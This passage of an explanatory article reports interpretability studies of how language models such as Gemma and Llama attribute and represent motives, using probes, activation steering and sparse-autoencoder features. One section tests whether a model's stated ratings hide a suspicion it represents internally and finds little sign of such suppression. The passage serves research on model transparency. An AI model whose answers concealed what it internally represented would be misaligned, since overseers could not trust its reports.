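- He hopes the tenant will have to move so that he can take the larger flat (self-interest).
- He wants to get the tenant into trouble (intent to harm).

Since the act and the background stay the same, a probe cannot succeed by learning that certain acts go with certain motives. The labels are also unusually reliable, because Tom is fictional and has whatever motive his author gives him. Three volunteers who read the texts agreed with the labels in 98 percent of their judgements.

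Wu and Shi fitted one probe per motive and tested each on events left out of the fitting. They kept only the layers where the probe ranked a text with its motive above one without it at least 80 percent of the time. The probe's reading also had to stay almost the same when they added a sentence with the irrelevant detail that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon.

They then gave Gemma the whistleblower story and took two measurements at the point where it was about to answer. The probe gave the internal reading. For the rating, they averaged the numbers from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability that the model would give each one, so equal chances of a 4 and a 5 count as 4.5. To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

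position = (value for Dr Bauer − average for texts with the opposite motive) ÷ (average for texts with this motive − average for texts with the opposite motive)

Concern and self-interest were treated as opposites, as were duty and intent to harm. Each rating for a motive was converted to a scale on which 1 is the average for texts that state that motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. Suppose Gemma's average rating for concern is 5 on texts that state concern and 2.5 on texts that state self-interest. A concern rating of 4.5 for Dr Bauer then becomes (4.5 − 2.5) ÷ (5 − 2.5) = 0.8. The probe's scores were converted with the same formula.

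| Motive | Internal reading, report to compliance department | Rating | Internal reading, report to authorities | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings and the internal readings were both low, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Wu and Shi conclude that the ratings do not leave out a suspicion that the model represents internally. For duty and concern, the ratings were well above the internal readings, from which Wu and Shi conclude that the model adds good motives when it answers.

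The concern probe scored Dr Bauer about as low as people who act for their own advantage, and the self-interest probe scored him about as low as people who act out of concern. The strongest signal was for duty. A program that had to label him "empathic" or "self-interested" would have had to choose between two motives when Gemma's internal activity showed almost no sign of either.

### How far to trust the probes

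The internal reading for concern may be too low throughout this story, which would make the gap between it and the rating look too large. When Dr Bauer stays silent, the internal reading is −0.82 and the rating is 0.11. Changing silence to a report to the compliance department raises the internal reading by 0.87 and the rating by only 0.68, which isn't what one would expect if the rating were exaggerated. Wu and Shi's check also suggests that the probe reads low here. When they added a sentence stating that Dr Bauer wanted to protect the patients, the reading for a report to the compliance department was 0.67, when it should have been about 1. Correcting for that shortfall would reduce the gap from 0.74 to about 0.4, so the surplus of concern is probably real but smaller than it looks.

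The result for duty is firmer. The same change from silence to a report raises the internal reading by 0.59 and the rating by 1.46. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of the people whom the training texts explicitly described as dutiful.

The small difference makes the finding that the model is not hiding self-interest look more secure than it is. Wu and Shi trained the probes on stated motives, but the whistleblower story can only imply one. To test whether the probes detect implied motives, they added sentences that gave Dr Bauer a reason without saying that he acted on it. The changes below are averaged over the three kinds of report, on a scale with slightly different zero points.

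| Added sentence | Motive it implies | Change in internal reading | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Bauer has a reason to resent Dr Schmitt | Intent to harm | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| The two are rivals for a position | Self-interest | +0.03 | +0.50 |
| Patients of his own are at risk | Concern for others | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| He has a professional duty to check the billing | Duty | +0.16 | +0.08 |

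The rivalry made Gemma rate self-interest much higher, but the probe's output barely changed. If the probe misses self-interest that affects the model's rating, it could also miss self-interest that the model takes into account but leaves out of its answer.

The probe for intent to harm passed this test, but the result is statistically weak. For a report to the compliance department, the rating was 0.12 below the internal reading, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −0.12 to 0.06. The estimate is at the edge of its interval, which is a sign that the result shifts when the researchers refit the probe on resampled events. A small amount of suppression therefore remains possible, but it would be modest compared with the gap between Gemma and human readers.

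### Motives the model mentions unprompted

Rating scales show the reader words like "humiliate". In Brotzeller's insurance experiment, 201 people instead wrote why an employee had either reported colleagues who misled customers or kept quiet about them. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending of the story. Between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of the human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues or to take revenge, compared with 0 to 1 percent of Gemma's.

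When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, 55 to 93 percent of Gemma's completions mentioned a malicious motive. So Gemma can readily attribute malice, but it seems to need a reason in the text, whereas some people come up with one themselves.

To check that the grudge mattered and not just the extra sentence, they also tried a sentence of the same length about Stephan moving his favourite armchair closer to the window. Malice stayed rare, at 0 to 7 percent, but the armchair sentence had a large effect on the other motives. When Stephan reported the matter internally, the share of completions that mentioned duty rose from 35 to 72 percent, and when he went to the regulator, it fell from 35 to 9 percent. At least with this model, a researcher who used such completions to label motives would get different labels depending on details that have nothing to do with motive.

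The coding has its own weakness, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided which motives each answer mentioned. Its percentages for the human answers correlated closely with those of Brotzeller's team (0.91), but it found duty more often than they had. Wu and Shi therefore used Claude to code both the human answers and Gemma's before comparing them. This is sensible, but it would not remove a bias that affects one kind of prose more than another.

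### Changing the internal activity

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Wu and Shi tested whether changing this kind of internal activity affects the ratings. They took the average activity for texts that state a motive, subtracted the average for texts that state its opposite, and added a fraction of the difference to Gemma's activity just before it answered.

Before any change, Gemma's ratings were 0.70 points below the human average for intent to harm and 0.89 below it for self-interest. Adding about nine tenths of the activity difference for either motive raised that motive's rating to the human level. The concern rating was 0.53 points too high, and shifting the activity towards self-interest by about a quarter of the difference corrected it. The duty rating hardly changed until the shift reached 0.8 of the difference, then fell steeply.

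These shifts affected more than one motive at a time. Raising intent to harm also raised self-interest almost to the human level. Oddly, shifting the activity away from concern and towards self-interest raised the rating for concern, from 0.53 points above the human average to 1.15. Wu and Shi describe the shifts as acting on good and bad motives as groups, but that doesn't explain why concern rose along with the bad motives.

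Another possible explanation is that the shift partly pushes Gemma to give higher ratings, whatever the motive. The researchers measured the activity just before Gemma rated a motive, and a text that states the motive calls for a high rating. This can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier run, a shift from concern towards intent to harm changed the ratings for harm but left one for concern nearly unchanged. Still, a shift could bring a rating to the human level without making the model infer the motive as human readers do. No single shift reproduced the human ratings of all four motives.

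### Is the difference from human readers an error?

Newer models also rate Dr Bauer more kindly than people do. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the whistleblower story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated his concern for others higher than humans did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. They rated self-interest lower by 0.10 to 1.46 points and intent to harm lower by 0.08 to 1.71. The smallest differences are negligible, so some of these models come close to human readers on some motives and endings. Outside researchers cannot see the models' internal activity, so they cannot tell whether the ratings arise as Gemma's do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a programme that supported Wu's work, but Wu and Shi declare that the company had no role in the study.

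Whether the difference is an error depends on the task. Both studies instructed the models to answer as an ordinary member of the German public would. By that standard the models were wrong, because the ordinary people who had already answered were more suspicious. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace survey participants with language models.

Nothing shows that either the models or the people misjudged Dr Bauer's motive, because he is a fictional character and his author gave him none. Human onlookers have biases of their own, and the people who suspected malice had no more evidence of it than the models did. The models were arguably more careful, since they waited for a reason before attributing a grudge. Their high ratings of concern are harder to defend this way, because the story gives no more evidence of concern than of malice.

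Some real whistleblowers act on grudges. If a tenth of them did, a reader who suspected a grudge only when given a hint would miss every case in which the writer left it out. The human readers would be wrongly suspecting honest people if hardly any did. To tell which mistake is occurring, a researcher would need reports by real people whose motives somebody had tested by changing their circumstances, and neither study has any. Both studies also rely mainly on a single story about fraud at work, where duty is an obvious motive, and the ratings could be quite different for an act such as a gift to a neighbour.

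### Features behind a model's own giving

Language models can also play the giver in a dictator game, deciding how to divide the money, and researchers can look for the internal activity that determines the amount they give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. The model gave away 46.4 percent on average with neutral instructions, 49.1 percent when told it was a generous decision maker, and 22.1 percent when told it was a selfish one.

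The researchers compared the generous and selfish versions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two versions. Replacing the activity of 328 of these in the generous version with their activity in the selfish version reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen others. The 328 features therefore influence how much the model gives.

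There is little evidence that the features also represent motives, even though their names suggest it. Zhang and colleagues named each feature based on the words it made more likely in the model's output. They called a feature "self-interested" if the top ten words included one from a list with entries such as "zero", "minimal" and "keep", and "fairness" if they included one such as "split", "equal" or "50". Most of these words describe amounts. A feature that makes "zero" more likely will reduce giving whether the reason is greed, spite or a belief that the other player is rich.

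The researchers then combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it in other games. In a trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent when they adjusted the model towards generosity, and fell to 2.8 percent when they adjusted it towards selfishness. The adjustment therefore affects more than one game, but sending more isn't clearly kinder, because a sender in a trust game may hope to profit.

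The ultimatum game is more revealing. When the model played the recipient, the "generous" adjustment raised the smallest offer it would accept. Someone who cared more about the other player would accept less, because a rejection leaves both with nothing. A preference for equal shares explains the result better than concern does, and so does a general tendency to choose numbers nearer the middle of the range. The adjustment barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't simply alter every number the model produces. The puzzles are a limited test, though, because each has one correct answer, whereas the model is free to choose how much to give.

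On this evidence, the features track how much the model gives, or a rule such as splitting equally, rather than a reason for giving. The design could hardly have isolated a reason, because the word that changed the persona also changed the amount. To look for motives, a researcher could hold the amount fixed by telling the model to give half, in one version because it feels for the other player and in another because people are watching. Any features that still differed would be responding to the stated reason, though perhaps only to its wording.
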